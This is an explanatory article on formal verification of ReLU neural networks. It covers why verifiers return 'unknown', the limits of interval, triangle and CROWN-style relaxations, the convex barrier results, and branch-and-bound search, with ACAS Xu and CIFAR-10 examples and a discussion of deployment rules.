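# When neural network verifiers return "unknown" and what deployment rules should follow

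## What a verifier is asked and what it can answer

Neural network verification means trying to prove that a trained neural network meets a stated condition on every input in a given set. Testing cannot do this because it covers only the inputs that somebody tried. A verifier, the program that attempts the proof, may find a proof or an input that breaks the condition, but quite often it finds neither and returns "unknown". The people responsible for the network must then decide whether to keep it out of use, deploy it under a monitor with a simpler system ready to take over, or settle for statistical evidence from samples. The right choice depends a good deal on what the verifier was trying to prove and why it stopped.

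### Networks, specifications and queries

A feedforward network turns one list of numbers into another by passing it through layers. Each hidden layer multiplies the values of the layer before by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases and applies a simple non-linear function to every entry. In most of the networks that verifiers take on, that function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive number alone and turns a negative one into zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, write the rule for layer i as

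V_i = ReLU(W_i · V_{i−1} + B_i)

where V_i holds the values of the layer, W_i its weights and B_i its biases. Training sets the weights and biases. After that they stay fixed, and the network is an ordinary function f from m inputs to n outputs. The ReLUs are what make it hard to reason about; without them f would be linear, and standard linear programming would answer the questions below.

A specification has two halves: a set of allowed inputs and a requirement on the outputs. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, put the general problem as deciding whether

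for all x: P(x) implies Q(f(x))

where P picks out the allowed inputs and Q is the requirement. Both usually consist of linear inequalities. A network, a specification and a time limit together make one query. The annual competition for these tools, VNN-COMP, calls the same bundle an instance, and the typical case that Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe is a classifier of handwritten digits, one image, one robustness threshold and one timeout. So a "verified network" is really a network with a list of proved queries.

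### An image classifier and a collision-avoidance system

Take a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. An image is 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, which makes 3,072 numbers. The network computes ten scores, and the class with the highest score is the label. Local robustness at an image x, with radius δ, is the property that the label stays the same for every x′ in which no number differs from the original by more than δ:

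if ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ δ, then label(x′) = label(x)

One radius in the 2026 competition is 2/255, or two steps on the usual 256-step brightness scale. A change that small is invisible to the eye, but it allows five possible values for each of 3,072 numbers. That gives up to 5^3072 different images, a number with more than two thousand digits, which is too many to test individually. A verifier covers all of them at once, along with every fractional value in between.

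A verifier's answer covers only the neighbourhood of one photograph. The inputs a classifier will receive in use are a small part of all possible inputs, and Cordeiro and colleagues point out that for most tasks nobody has a precise mathematical definition of that part. Researchers usually substitute a collection of small regions around the images in a dataset.

The other example comes from aviation, where an engineer can state what the specification means without referring to a dataset. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system that tells unmanned aircraft whether and how to turn. Its developers built it as a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, large enough to be a problem on certified avionics hardware, and then explored replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that need less than three megabytes. There is one network for each combination of the previous advisory (five options)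 and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six hidden layers and takes five inputs: the distance to the intruder, the angle to it, its relative heading, and the two aircraft's speeds. It computes a score for each of the five advisories ("clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right), and the system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

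Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of these networks. Property 3 concerns an intruder that is straight ahead and coming closer, and requires that the network not advise "clear of conflict". In numbers, the input set is:

- distance between 1,500 and 1,800 feet
- angle to the intruder between −0.06 and 0.06 radians, about three and a half degrees either side of dead ahead
- relative heading of at least 3.10 radians, so nearly opposite
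- own speed of at least 980 feet per second, intruder speed of at least 960

At those speeds the aircraft close the horizontal gap in under a second. Property 3 requires that the score for "clear of conflict" not be the lowest of the five. Engineers had earlier tested the collision-avoidance system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, which Katz and colleagues considered insufficient for a network whose inputs vary continuously. Their verifier proved property 3 on all 42 networks they tried, in a little under eight hours in total.

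### Five outcomes, and why "unsat" is good news

Verifiers work on the negation of the property. They search for an input that the specification allows but whose output breaks the requirement, and either find one or show that none exists. Queries in VNN-LIB, the standard query language, take the same form. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines a query as satisfiable if some input makes all of its assertions true at once, and as unsatisfiable otherwise. The person writing the query therefore has to negate the desired property by hand. For property 3, the query asserts the input ranges above and that the "clear of conflict" score is less than or equal to each of the other four. For local robustness, it asserts that the image lies within the radius and that at least one of the nine wrong classes scores at least as high as the right one.

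The tool prints "unsat", short for unsatisfiable, if no input violates the property, and "sat" if it finds one that does. These names are easy to misread because "unsat" looks like a failure and "sat" looks like a success.

| Outcome | What tools print | What the run has established |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | "unsat" or "holds" | No input in the set breaks the requirement |
| Violated | "sat" or "violated" | At least one input breaks it, and the tool supplies that input |
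| Unknown | "unknown" | Neither; the method finished without an answer |
| Timeout | "timeout" | Neither; the time limit came first |
| Error | an error message, or nothing | Neither; the tool crashed, ran out of memory or could not handle the query |

Here, "inconclusive result" refers to any of the outcomes in the last three rows. The formal definition allows only two values, satisfiable and unsatisfiable, because a counterexample either exists for a given network and specification or does not. An inconclusive result means that one run of one tool did not determine which.

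Ladner and colleagues report that the competition awards ten points for a correct answer of either kind, gives none for unknown, timeout or error, and deducts 150 for a wrong answer. One wrong answer cancels the points from fifteen correct ones, so a tool does better to give no answer when its result is doubtful.

A verifier's definite answers are only as good as the specification. Property 2 for ACAS Xu requires that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. Katz and colleagues found violations on 35 of the 36 networks for which they got an answer. The behaviour later turned out to be acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. The verifier had correctly found violations, but the property was stricter than necessary.

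### Sound and complete

A verifier is sound if whatever it reports as proved is true. It is complete if, given unlimited time and memory, it settles every query in its class. Soundness alone does not make a verifier useful, because one that always returns "unknown" is sound.

Some tools give up soundness on purpose. SobolBox, an entrant in the 2026 competition, samples the network's outputs, searches for their extremes and reports "unsat" if the extremes it finds satisfy the requirement. Its developer calls such results high-confidence but unsound, since the search may have missed a more extreme output. It is more common to give up completeness. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal baseline in the same competition, first runs a falsifier, which searches for counterexamples but cannot prove that none exist. If the falsifier finds none, the tool computes guaranteed bounds on the outputs. If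 those bounds establish the requirement, it reports a proof. Otherwise it prints "unknown" and stops.

A complete verifier is guaranteed to answer every query in a given class, but only if it has unlimited time. For the Reluplex method of Katz and colleagues, that class covers networks with ReLUs and conditions made of linear inequalities. Katz and colleagues proved the method sound and complete in exact arithmetic, but they do not guarantee soundness for the program, which rounds. When they ran it, five of the ACAS Xu queries timed out, though a complete method would in principle answer them given more time. Four were for property 1, which took more than four and a half days of computing on the 41 networks where it did finish. The fifth was for property 7, which says that the network never advises a strong turn when vertical separation is large. Its input set includes every angle and every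 distance up to 60,760 feet.

The 2026 competition included the same ten properties in 186 queries, with a limit of 116 seconds each, and three tools settled every query.

### A true claim that gets no proof

A network small enough to check by hand shows how a sound verifier can fail on a true property. It has one input, two hidden neurons and one output, the same shape as the network that Katz and colleagues use for their own worked example:

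f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

When x is positive, the first term is x and the second is zero. When x is negative, the first term is zero and the second is −x. So f(x) is the absolute value of x, and it never exceeds 1 for inputs between −1 and 1. Suppose the specification is that f(x) ≤ 1.5 for every x in [−1, 1]. The specification holds with a margin of 0.5.

Now suppose the verifier uses interval arithmetic, the cheapest way to get guaranteed bounds. It carries a lowest and a highest possible value through the network, one step at a time:

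1. The input x lies in [−1, 1], and therefore −x lies in [−1, 1] as well.
2. ReLU cuts off everything below zero, so each hidden neuron has a value in [0, 1].
3. The output is the sum of the two, so it lies in [0 + 0, 1 + 1] = [0, 2].

The upper bound of 2 is correct, because f(x) never exceeds it, but it is above 1.5, so the verifier cannot report a proof. No input gives an output above 1, so a falsifier cannot find a violation either, and the verifier returns "unknown".

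The slack comes from step 3, where interval arithmetic keeps a separate range for each neuron and ignores that they share an input. For the output to reach 2, x would have to be 1 for the first neuron and −1 for the second, which is impossible. Such slack arises at unstable neurons, whose input can be positive or negative within the set, and both neurons here are unstable.

The same verifier proves f(x) ≤ 2, and a falsifier that tries x = 1 finds a counterexample to the false claim f(x) ≤ 0.9. The verifier fails only for thresholds from 1 up to, but not including, 2, where every claim is true but it can prove none of them. Methods with tighter bounds can narrow this range, and splitting the input interval at zero eliminates it for this network. Giving interval arithmetic more time doesn't help, because it finishes after a few additions.

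### Three causes that call for different responses

Loose bounds are one cause of an inconclusive result. The method finishes, but its approximation is too coarse to settle this property on this network. A stronger method might help, as might retraining the network so that its bounds are tighter.

When a verifier runs out of time or memory, more hours, a bigger machine or a smaller input set may well produce an answer. Many verifiers keep refining their analysis until they reach a result or a limit. NNV, from Vanderbilt University, starts with a coarse approximation, moves on to less conservative ones and then, where it can, to exact analysis, and stops at a proof or at the timeout. The size of the input set can greatly affect the running time. In the robustness tests that Katz and colleagues ran on one ACAS Xu network, a proof at one of the points took six seconds for a radius of 0.01 and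 about four hours for a radius of 0.1. The time limit itself can be quite arbitrary. Ladner and colleagues explain that the competition's 116-second limit, which has nothing to do with aircraft, lets 186 queries fit into six hours.

Some queries fail because the tool cannot process them. Bright, from the University of Kent, supports only fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLUs. Agate, another entrant, could not yet read strict inequalities or handle operations whose output shape depends on the input. When a tool fails for such a reason, it has not analysed the network, so the result contains no information about it. The remedy is to use another tool, or an equivalent network built from operations that the tool supports. Some of these failures should become easier to foresee, because *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced a common command line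 through which users can check what a verifier supports before submitting a query.

The output "unknown" does not reliably distinguish these cases. SobolBox prints "unknown" when its analysis is inconclusive, but also when a network has more than 21,201 effective inputs, the limit of its sampling scheme. Giving all of these results zero points makes sense for ranking tools, but not for deciding whether to deploy a network. A deployment rule has to specify whether a developer may retry after a timeout, and with how much more time. Otherwise the verdict depends on how long somebody chose to wait. The rule also has to specify whether "unknown" from a weak method obliges the developer to try a stronger one. It should count an unsupported operation as a verification that never took place.

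Above all, a deployment rule has to specify whether an inconclusive result permits deployment. "Deploy only if proved" and "deploy unless violated" differ only on queries without a definite answer, where the first rule blocks deployment and the second allows it. SuperSimple left 94 of the 186 ACAS Xu queries open in 2026, and the answers of the stronger tools show that 85 of those properties hold and nine do not. With SuperSimple as the only verifier, "deploy only if proved" would have rejected the 85 properties that hold along with the nine that do not, and "deploy unless violated" would have accepted all 94.

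## How bounding methods work and which true properties they cannot prove

A bounding method computes a relaxation, a larger and simpler set that contains every value the network can produce, and checks the requirement on that set. If every point in the relaxation meets the requirement, so does every real output, and the verifier has a proof. If some point fails, it may be a real output or a by-product of the simplification, and the method cannot determine which. For a requirement of the form f(x) ≥ 0, *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) states the rule in terms of the computed lower bound. A bound of zero or more proves the property, and a negative bound allows no conclusion.

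Interval arithmetic, which returned "unknown" for ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) ≤ 1.5, is the crudest relaxation in common use. Tighter relaxations prove that claim easily but fail to prove other true properties, and for a large family of methods, no amount of tightening eliminates all such failures.

### Interval propagation

Interval propagation encloses each layer in a box, with one range per neuron. Suppose the values v entering a layer lie between l and u. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, give the bounds on Wv + b as

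W(l + u)/2 + b ± |W|(u − l)/2

where |W| is the weight matrix with every entry made positive. So the method pushes the centre of the box through the layer and then widens the result according to the size of the weights. A ReLU turns the range [l, u] into [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)]. All this costs little more than running the network twice.

The range computed for a single ReLU is exact if its input range is exact. Ranges become too wide when later layers combine neurons that share an input, as in the ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) example.

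### The triangle relaxation

A tighter method keeps track of how a neuron's output y depends on its input z. For an unstable neuron, z runs from a negative l to a positive u. The graph of y = ReLU(z) then runs flat from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and rises to (u, u). This bent line is not convex, meaning that a straight segment between two of its points can leave it. The smallest convex set around it is the triangle with those three corners, which three inequalities describe:

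- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

In the running example, both hidden neurons have l = −1 and u = 1. The third inequality gives y₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2 for the first neuron and y₂ ≤ (−x + 1)/2 for the second. These bounds sum to 1 for every x, so the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1 on f(x), which is the true maximum. This proves f(x) ≤ 1.5.

For a deeper network, the verifier collects these inequalities for all unstable neurons, adds the linear equations that connect the layers, and passes them all to a linear programming solver. It first needs l and u for every neuron, and tighter values make thinner triangles. Finding the best values requires solving two more linear programs per neuron, which takes a lot of computation for a network with many thousands of neurons.

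### CROWN and alpha-CROWN

CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced, does without the solver. It keeps two lines per unstable neuron: the upper edge of the triangle, and one lower line y ≥ αz with a slope α between 0 and 1. To find an upper bound on the output, it works backwards:

1. Write the output as a linear expression in the neurons of the last hidden layer.
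2. Replace each neuron that has a positive coefficient by its upper line, and each neuron that has a negative coefficient by its lower line.
3. Substitute the weights and biases of that layer, which gives a linear expression in the neurons of the layer before.
4. Repeat until only the network's inputs remain, so that f(x) ≤ a·x + c.
5. Maximise this expression over the input set. For a box with centre x₀ and radius δ, the maximum is a·x₀ + c plus δ times the sum of the absolute values of a.

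The method computes a lower bound the same way, but with the two lines exchanged. It also computes the bounds l and u for each hidden neuron this way, treating that neuron as the output. Zhang and colleagues certified a radius around one input to a network with over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on a single processor core.

CROWN improves on intervals because it substitutes numbers only in step 5. In the running example, the terms in x have cancelled by then, and CROWN also gets f(x) ≤ 1.

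The tightness of the lower bound depends on the slopes. Replacing the two neurons by lower lines with slopes α₁ and α₂ gives f(x) ≥ α₁x − α₂x, whose minimum over [−1, 1] is −|α₁ − α₂|. Equal slopes give the true minimum, 0, but slopes of 1 and 0 give −1, which is too weak to prove even f(x) ≥ −0.5. CROWN sets each slope by a rule of thumb. Alpha-CROWN, the optimised form from Xu and colleagues, improves the slopes by gradient descent. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the result is sound even if the optimiser stops early.

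If the ranges l and u are fixed, the best slopes give exactly the same bound as the linear program. Alpha-CROWN can still find a tighter bound because the ranges of later neurons depend on the slopes of earlier ones. Its optimiser tightens the ranges as it improves the slopes, whereas the linear program keeps the ranges fixed. Xu and colleagues also found alpha-CROWN one or two orders of magnitude faster than solving the linear program, since it runs on graphics processors.

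### Relaxing several neurons together

The triangle relaxation can give loose bounds even for two neurons with the same input. In *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) use the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) on [−1, 1], whose output is always 0. At x = 0, each triangle permits any value from 0 to 0.5, so the difference can reach 0.5. If y₁ and y₂ are the two neurons' outputs, the inequality y₁ − y₂ ≤ 0 would rule out positive differences. The triangle relaxation can't include it because each triangle constrains only one neuron, but a multi-neuron relaxation adds inequalities of this kind.

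Computing the larger of two numbers is a similar case. A network can compute max(x₁, x₂) as x₂ + y, where y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂). With both inputs between 0 and 1, the true maximum is 1, but the triangle gives an upper bound of (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5. Adding the inequality y ≤ 1 − x₂, which holds because neither input exceeds 1, lowers the bound to 1.

| Function | True maximum | Intervals | Triangle | Joint relaxation |
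|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), x in [−1, 1] | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), x in [−1, 1] | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), both in [0, 1] | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |

Joint inequalities for every neuron take a lot of computation. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, compute them for only a few neurons, which they choose using the heuristics that search-based verifiers use to decide where to split a problem. They added this method to the verifier Marabou and tested it on robustness queries for handwritten-digit classifiers. The new version solved 49% more queries than the basic one and took 17% less time.

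The shape of the input set also affects how tight the bounds are. Some specifications limit the Euclidean size of the whole change to an image instead of the change to each pixel, so the allowed inputs form a ball. For an image of 3,072 numbers, the corners of the smallest box around the ball are about 55 times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. Alpha-CROWN encloses the inputs to each layer's ReLUs in such a box, so its bounds must hold for many combinations of values that cannot occur. Semidefinite relaxations, which use quadratic constraints as well as linear ones, follow the ball much more closely, but they become prohibitively slow beyond about 10,000 neurons. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, replace the semidefinite constraints with conditions that need less computation and fit into bound propagation.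 On five image classifiers, this raised certified accuracy, the share of test images classified correctly and proved robust, by 17% to 57.5% over earlier methods. Many of the inconclusive results on those networks therefore came from loose bounds that a better method could tighten.

### What interval propagation cannot prove

Some slack remains however the network is designed. In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) proved that for any network classifying just three points, there is a valid specification that interval analysis cannot prove. The points are −2, 0 and 2 on a line, and the output must be positive at 0 and negative at the other two. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so the sign can stay constant around each point for every radius below 1. A network with one hidden layer can have this property, but interval propagation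 cannot prove it at every radius below 1 for any feedforward ReLU network, whatever its size or shape.

The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose such a network exists. Its output is positive everywhere between −1 and 1 and negative just outside, so by continuity it is exactly 0 at −1 and at 1.
2. Mirman and colleagues show that when a ReLU network maps two different inputs to the same value, there is a smaller interval, strictly between those inputs, for which interval propagation already includes that value in the output range. Here the value is 0 and the smaller interval is some [a, b] inside (−1, 1).
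3. Take a radius below 1 that is large enough to cover [a, b]. The computed output range at that radius includes 0, so interval propagation cannot prove that the output is positive, which contradicts the assumption.

The radius at which the proof fails depends on the network. For any single radius below 1, some network classifies the three points and has an interval proof, but no network has one for all such radii. The first claim follows from an earlier result in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019). For every continuous function and every error, however small, some ReLU network approximates the function with interval bounds that are within that error of the function's true range on every box. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) extends this result to other activation functions.

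The impossibility theorem may explain less than Mirman and colleagues suggest. They offer it as the reason why certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 had stalled at about 60% while ordinary accuracy was above 95%. But those figures are for a fixed radius, where the 2019 theorem guarantees that some network is as accurate as the best one, and that intervals can prove about as much for it as a complete verifier can prove for the best one. Baader and colleagues argue that if nobody finds such a network, the network was too small or the training failed. The impossibility result is more restrictive for networks with a single hidden layer. If the points alternate in sign, are 2 apart and have outputs of exactly +1 or −1, no such network has an interval proof at radius α for ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points, which means nine or more at a radius of 0.5.

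Whether interval propagation succeeds can also depend on how a network computes its function. Baader and colleagues give two small ReLU networks that compute the same function, which falls from 1 to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. For these inputs, interval propagation gives the range [0, 1.5] for one network and the exact range, [0, 1], for the other. Rewriting a network without changing its outputs may therefore remove an "unknown". But finding a version that interval propagation can verify is NP-hard, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist.

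### The barrier for one neuron at a time

Tighter methods that still relax each neuron separately share a limit. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, put interval propagation, CROWN and a range of related methods into one framework. On a ReLU network, none of these methods can give a tighter bound than the linear program that uses a triangle for every unstable neuron and computes l and u with linear programs of the same kind. Salman and colleagues proved that the same limit applies to methods that use the dual problem, an alternative formulation in which every candidate solution gives a valid bound. It also applies to alpha-CROWN, which outperforms only linear programs with looser values of l and u. The framework leaves out semidefinite relaxations, joint constraints on several neurons, and methods that combine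 relaxation with exact search.

To find out whether the limit matters in practice, Salman and colleagues computed the best triangle bounds for small networks, which took a cluster of 1,000 machines and more than 22 years of processor time. The networks in the table below have two hidden layers of 100 neurons and classify MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The table gives shares of the test images, and misclassified images count both as failures and as images without a proof.

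| How the network was trained | Radius | Known failures | No proof by exact search | No proof by best triangle bounds | No proof by fast bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normally | 0.03 | 20.43% | 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 16.25% | 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| With a relaxation in the training objective | 0.1 | 14.45% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

With an hour per image, exact search proved the network trained on adversarial examples robust on 65.63% of the test images, and the best triangle bounds did so on 38.41%. So for at least 27% of the images, the property was true but no method in the framework could prove it. The triangle bounds took much more computing than the fast bounds, but proved robustness for only about ten percentage points more of the images. The gap between the triangle bounds and exact search is under three points for the third network,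 because its training penalised loose bounds.

Salman and colleagues also found that, for normally and adversarially trained MNIST networks, the largest radius at which they could prove robustness was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the smallest radius at which an attack succeeded. This is weaker evidence because it comes from only ten images, and some of the gap may be due to attacks that missed a closer counterexample.

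For many functions of one input, it is possible to design a network on which the triangle relaxation has no slack. Baader and colleagues showed in 2023 that every convex piecewise linear function of one number has a ReLU network that the triangle relaxation bounds exactly on every interval. With two inputs, this fails even for the maximum. Every finite ReLU network that computes max(x, y) has some box on which the triangle bounds are loose. The exact range is still easy to find by evaluating the maximum at the lowest and highest corners of the box, because the maximum never decreases when either input increases.

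### A barrier for every convex relaxation

The joint relaxation had no slack on any of the three small functions above, but joint constraints within a single layer cannot eliminate slack in general. Mao and colleagues proved that even the tightest relaxation that handles one layer at a time, with all the layer's neurons taken together, is incomplete. Experiments could not settle this, since one can always include more neurons. They have also formalised the proof in the proof checker Lean.

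Their example has two inputs, each between −1 and 1, and a first layer of two neurons:

u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5)

u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5)

The rest of the network computes f = |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, building each absolute value from two ReLUs as in the running example. So f is the distance from (u₁, u₂) to (1, 1), measured along the axes.

If u₁ and u₂ are both positive, their sum is −2x₁ − 1, which is at most 1. The possible pairs therefore fill the triangle between (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), plus two line segments along the axes, from (1, 0) to (2, 0) and from (0, 1) to (0, 2). In the triangle, f equals 2 − u₁ − u₂, which is at least 1. On the segments, one of the two values is 0, which contributes 1 to f, so f is again at least 1. The true minimum of f is 1.

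The inputs (−1, −1) and (−1, 1) produce the two tips, (2, 0) and (0, 2). Any convex set that contains both tips also contains their midpoint, (1, 1). The network never reaches that point, but every convex relaxation of the first layer includes it. The constraints for later layers cannot exclude it, because they only relate u₁ and u₂ to later values and must permit every pair that the first layer's relaxation permits. At (1, 1), f is 0, so the relaxation's lower bound cannot exceed 0. No method of this kind can therefore prove that f ≥ 0.5, although the claim is true with a margin of 0.5.

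Mao and colleagues show that the error can be arbitrarily large. For any convex input set bounded by linear inequalities and containing more than one point, and for any number T, some network has a true minimum at least T above the computed one. Multiplying the output weights by 1,000, for instance, turns the gap of 1 in the example into a gap of 1,000. They also prove that the computed range can be any number of times wider than the true range, which scaling the weights cannot achieve by itself because it widens both ranges by the same factor.

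Letting constraints span several layers does not remove this limit in general. A constraint that connected the inputs x₁ and x₂ directly to f could exclude (1, 1), but Mao and colleagues insert layers that copy their input between the two halves of the network. The function stays the same, and with enough copying layers no constraint reaches from one half to the other. This construction works against constraints that span any fixed number of layers, and even against those that span 99% of a network's depth. A relaxation that spans all the layers at once is exact, but computing it means solving the original problem. The result also holds for other common activation functions, including the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent. Mao and colleagues call it the universal convex barrier because it extends the limit that Salman and colleagues found for single neurons to convex relaxations in general.

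The theorem shows that each such relaxation fails on some network, but not how often this happens on networks that people train. The measurements by Salman and colleagues give some idea of the frequency, but only for the triangle relaxation and small networks. Slack prevents a proof only when the specification's threshold falls inside it. In the example, a verifier whose best lower bound on f is 0 can still prove f ≥ −0.5.

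### Rewriting the network or splitting the input set

Mao and colleagues describe two ways around the barrier. One is to add a few layers that clip the output to its true range. In the example f lies between 1 and 2, and the new output is

g = 1 + ReLU(f − 1) − ReLU(f − 2)

For every real input, g equals f. The impossible value f = 0 becomes g = 1. A joint relaxation of the two new neurons includes the constraint that their difference lies between 0 and 1, so the computed range of g is exactly [1, 2]. However, the clipping layers contain the true minimum and maximum of f, which the verifier was supposed to find. Mao and colleagues say the construction is not practical. Its value is theoretical. It shows that every continuous piecewise linear function has some network that the tightest layer-by-layer relaxation bounds exactly on a given input set, whereas the triangle relaxation cannot do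 this even for the maximum of two numbers.

The other way is to split the input set and bound each piece separately. In the example it is enough to fix the sign of the input to each first-layer ReLU, which makes four cases:

- Both inputs are positive. The pair (u₁, u₂) lies in the triangle, and f = 2 − u₁ − u₂ is at least 1.
- Only the first is positive. Then u₂ = 0, and |u₂ − 1| = 1 already gives f ≥ 1.
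- Only the second is positive. Then u₁ = 0, and again f ≥ 1.
- Neither is positive. Then u₁ = u₂ = 0 and f = 2.

The tips (2, 0) and (0, 2) now belong to different pieces, so no piece has to include the point between them. Mao and colleagues prove that the tightest layer-by-layer relaxation is exact whenever the image of each piece stays convex after every layer. Branch and bound, the search procedure behind most complete verifiers, also divides a query into easier cases.

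Branch and bound can need exponentially many pieces to get exact bounds. With a single-neuron relaxation, the maximum of d inputs, each between 0 and 1, requires 2^(d−1) pieces, which is over a million for 21 inputs. The tightest layer-by-layer relaxation needs only one, because for this network the image of the whole input set stays convex at every layer. Mao and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, this relaxation never needs more pieces than a single-neuron relaxation does. But each piece takes more computation to bound, and dividing a set so that all its images are convex can also take a lot of computation. Mao and colleagues leave a practical algorithm to future work.

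### When "unknown" is permanent

A verifier that uses only one relaxation will never prove a true property that lies in that relaxation's slack. Interval propagation and CROWN perform a fixed sequence of calculations, so neither extra time nor a second run changes their bounds. Alpha-CROWN's bounds improve with more time while its slopes are still improving, but they level off at or below the single-neuron limit. SuperSimple computes its bounds once, so it will return "unknown" on such a property even if the time limit is raised from 116 seconds to 116 hours.

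When a pure bounding method returns "unknown", raising the time limit won't help, as it might after a timeout in a complete verifier. Developers have to change the relaxation, the network, or the input set, for example by dividing the set into smaller pieces. A deployment rule that lets developers retry an inconclusive query should require one of these changes if the first attempt used bounds alone.

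## How exhaustive search works and why no verifier is fast on every network

When its bounds are too loose to settle a query, a complete verifier divides the query into smaller cases, bounds each one, and divides again any case that remains unsettled. The number of cases can double with every unstable neuron, and there are strong reasons from complexity theory to think that no method avoids such growth on every network.

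### Splitting a query into cases

In the form of branch and bound that *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) sets out, the search works roughly like this:

1. Compute bounds on the output for the current case, using a relaxation such as intervals or CROWN.
2. If the bounds establish the requirement, close the case.
3. If an input turns up that breaks the requirement, stop and report a violation.
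4. Otherwise, split the case in two and treat each half the same way.
5. When no open case remains, report a proof.

Take f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) on [−1, 1] again, with the requirement f(x) ≤ 1.5. Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 2, so the verifier splits the input set at 0:

- For x in [0, 1], the first neuron's output lies in [0, 1]. The second neuron's input, −x, is never positive, so its output is 0. The sum is at most 1.
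- For x in [−1, 0], the two neurons swap roles, and the sum is again at most 1.

Both bounds are below 1.5, so the verifier proves the claim after three bound computations. Both neurons are stable in each half, so the network is linear there and the bounds are exact. The same two cases are therefore enough to prove or refute the claim for any other threshold. For example, they prove f(x) ≤ 1, and they refute f(x) ≤ 0.9 because f(x) = x in the right half, which gives the counterexample x = 1.

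In this network, cutting the input range at 0 is the same as fixing the sign of the first neuron's input, because that input is x itself. In larger networks, these are different operations. Input splitting cuts the range of one input in two. ReLU splitting picks an unstable neuron with input z and adds the condition z ≥ 0 to one case and z ≤ 0 to the other. The neuron's output is then z in the first case and 0 in the second, so the verifier no longer has to relax it.

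Input splitting works well for the five inputs of ACAS Xu, where halving every range once gives only 32 boxes. For an image of 3,072 numbers, it would give 2^3072 boxes. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) splits ReLUs instead because that is more effective when there are many inputs. Input splitting can also run forever, as it does on the true claim that ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) ≤ 0 on [−1, 1]. On a positive piece [a, b], interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of b − a, which is above 0 however thin the piece is. Repeated halving can prove that the difference is at most 0.01, using 128 pieces between 0 and 1, but never that it is at most 0. Splitting on the ReLU proves the claim immediately if the verifier then treats the network as linear in each case, since x − x = 0 on the positive side.

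ReLU splitting always finishes because a network has finitely many neurons. As *Learning to Split* (2025) explains, once every ReLU has a fixed sign, the whole network is one linear function, and the remaining question is easy to answer with a linear program.

### Why k unstable neurons can mean 2^k cases

Each unstable neuron doubles the number of sign combinations, so k unstable neurons give 2^k combinations. Twenty give about a million. If all 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network were unstable, the number of combinations would have 91 digits.

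A successful search examines only a tiny part of this tree. When the bounds close a case early, the search can skip every combination below it. One split can also stabilise other neurons, as in the running example, and many combinations correspond to no input at all. Verifiers therefore recompute the bounds after each split, which Shmuel and Katz describe as a way to limit how fast the tree grows.

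The order of the splits can greatly affect how long verification takes. *Learning to Split* gives an example of a small network with the query y ≤ −0.5. If the verifier splits on one neuron first, it finds a contradiction immediately and discards half the tree. If it starts with another, the split establishes only that x₁ ≤ x₂ in one half and x₁ ≥ x₂ in the other, and the verifier has to keep splitting both. Trying every neuron to see which split helps most would take too long, so *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) uses a quick estimate of how much each split would improve the bound and picks the neuron with the best score. A bad estimate can't make the answer wrong, but it can cause a timeout on a proof that would otherwise take seconds.

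### Mixed-integer, SMT and GPU tools

Complete verifiers differ mainly in how they bound a case and when they split.

Mixed-integer programming tools hand the whole query to a general-purpose optimiser. Each unstable neuron gets an extra variable a that must be 0 or 1. In the encoding that Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, uses for numerical checks, a neuron with input z between l and u and output y has four constraints:

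- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ u·a
- y ≤ z − l(1 − a)

Setting a = 1 forces y = z, and setting a = 0 forces y = 0. If a can take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints describe exactly the triangle relaxation. The optimiser typically solves this easier problem first, then branches on variables with fractional values in the solution.

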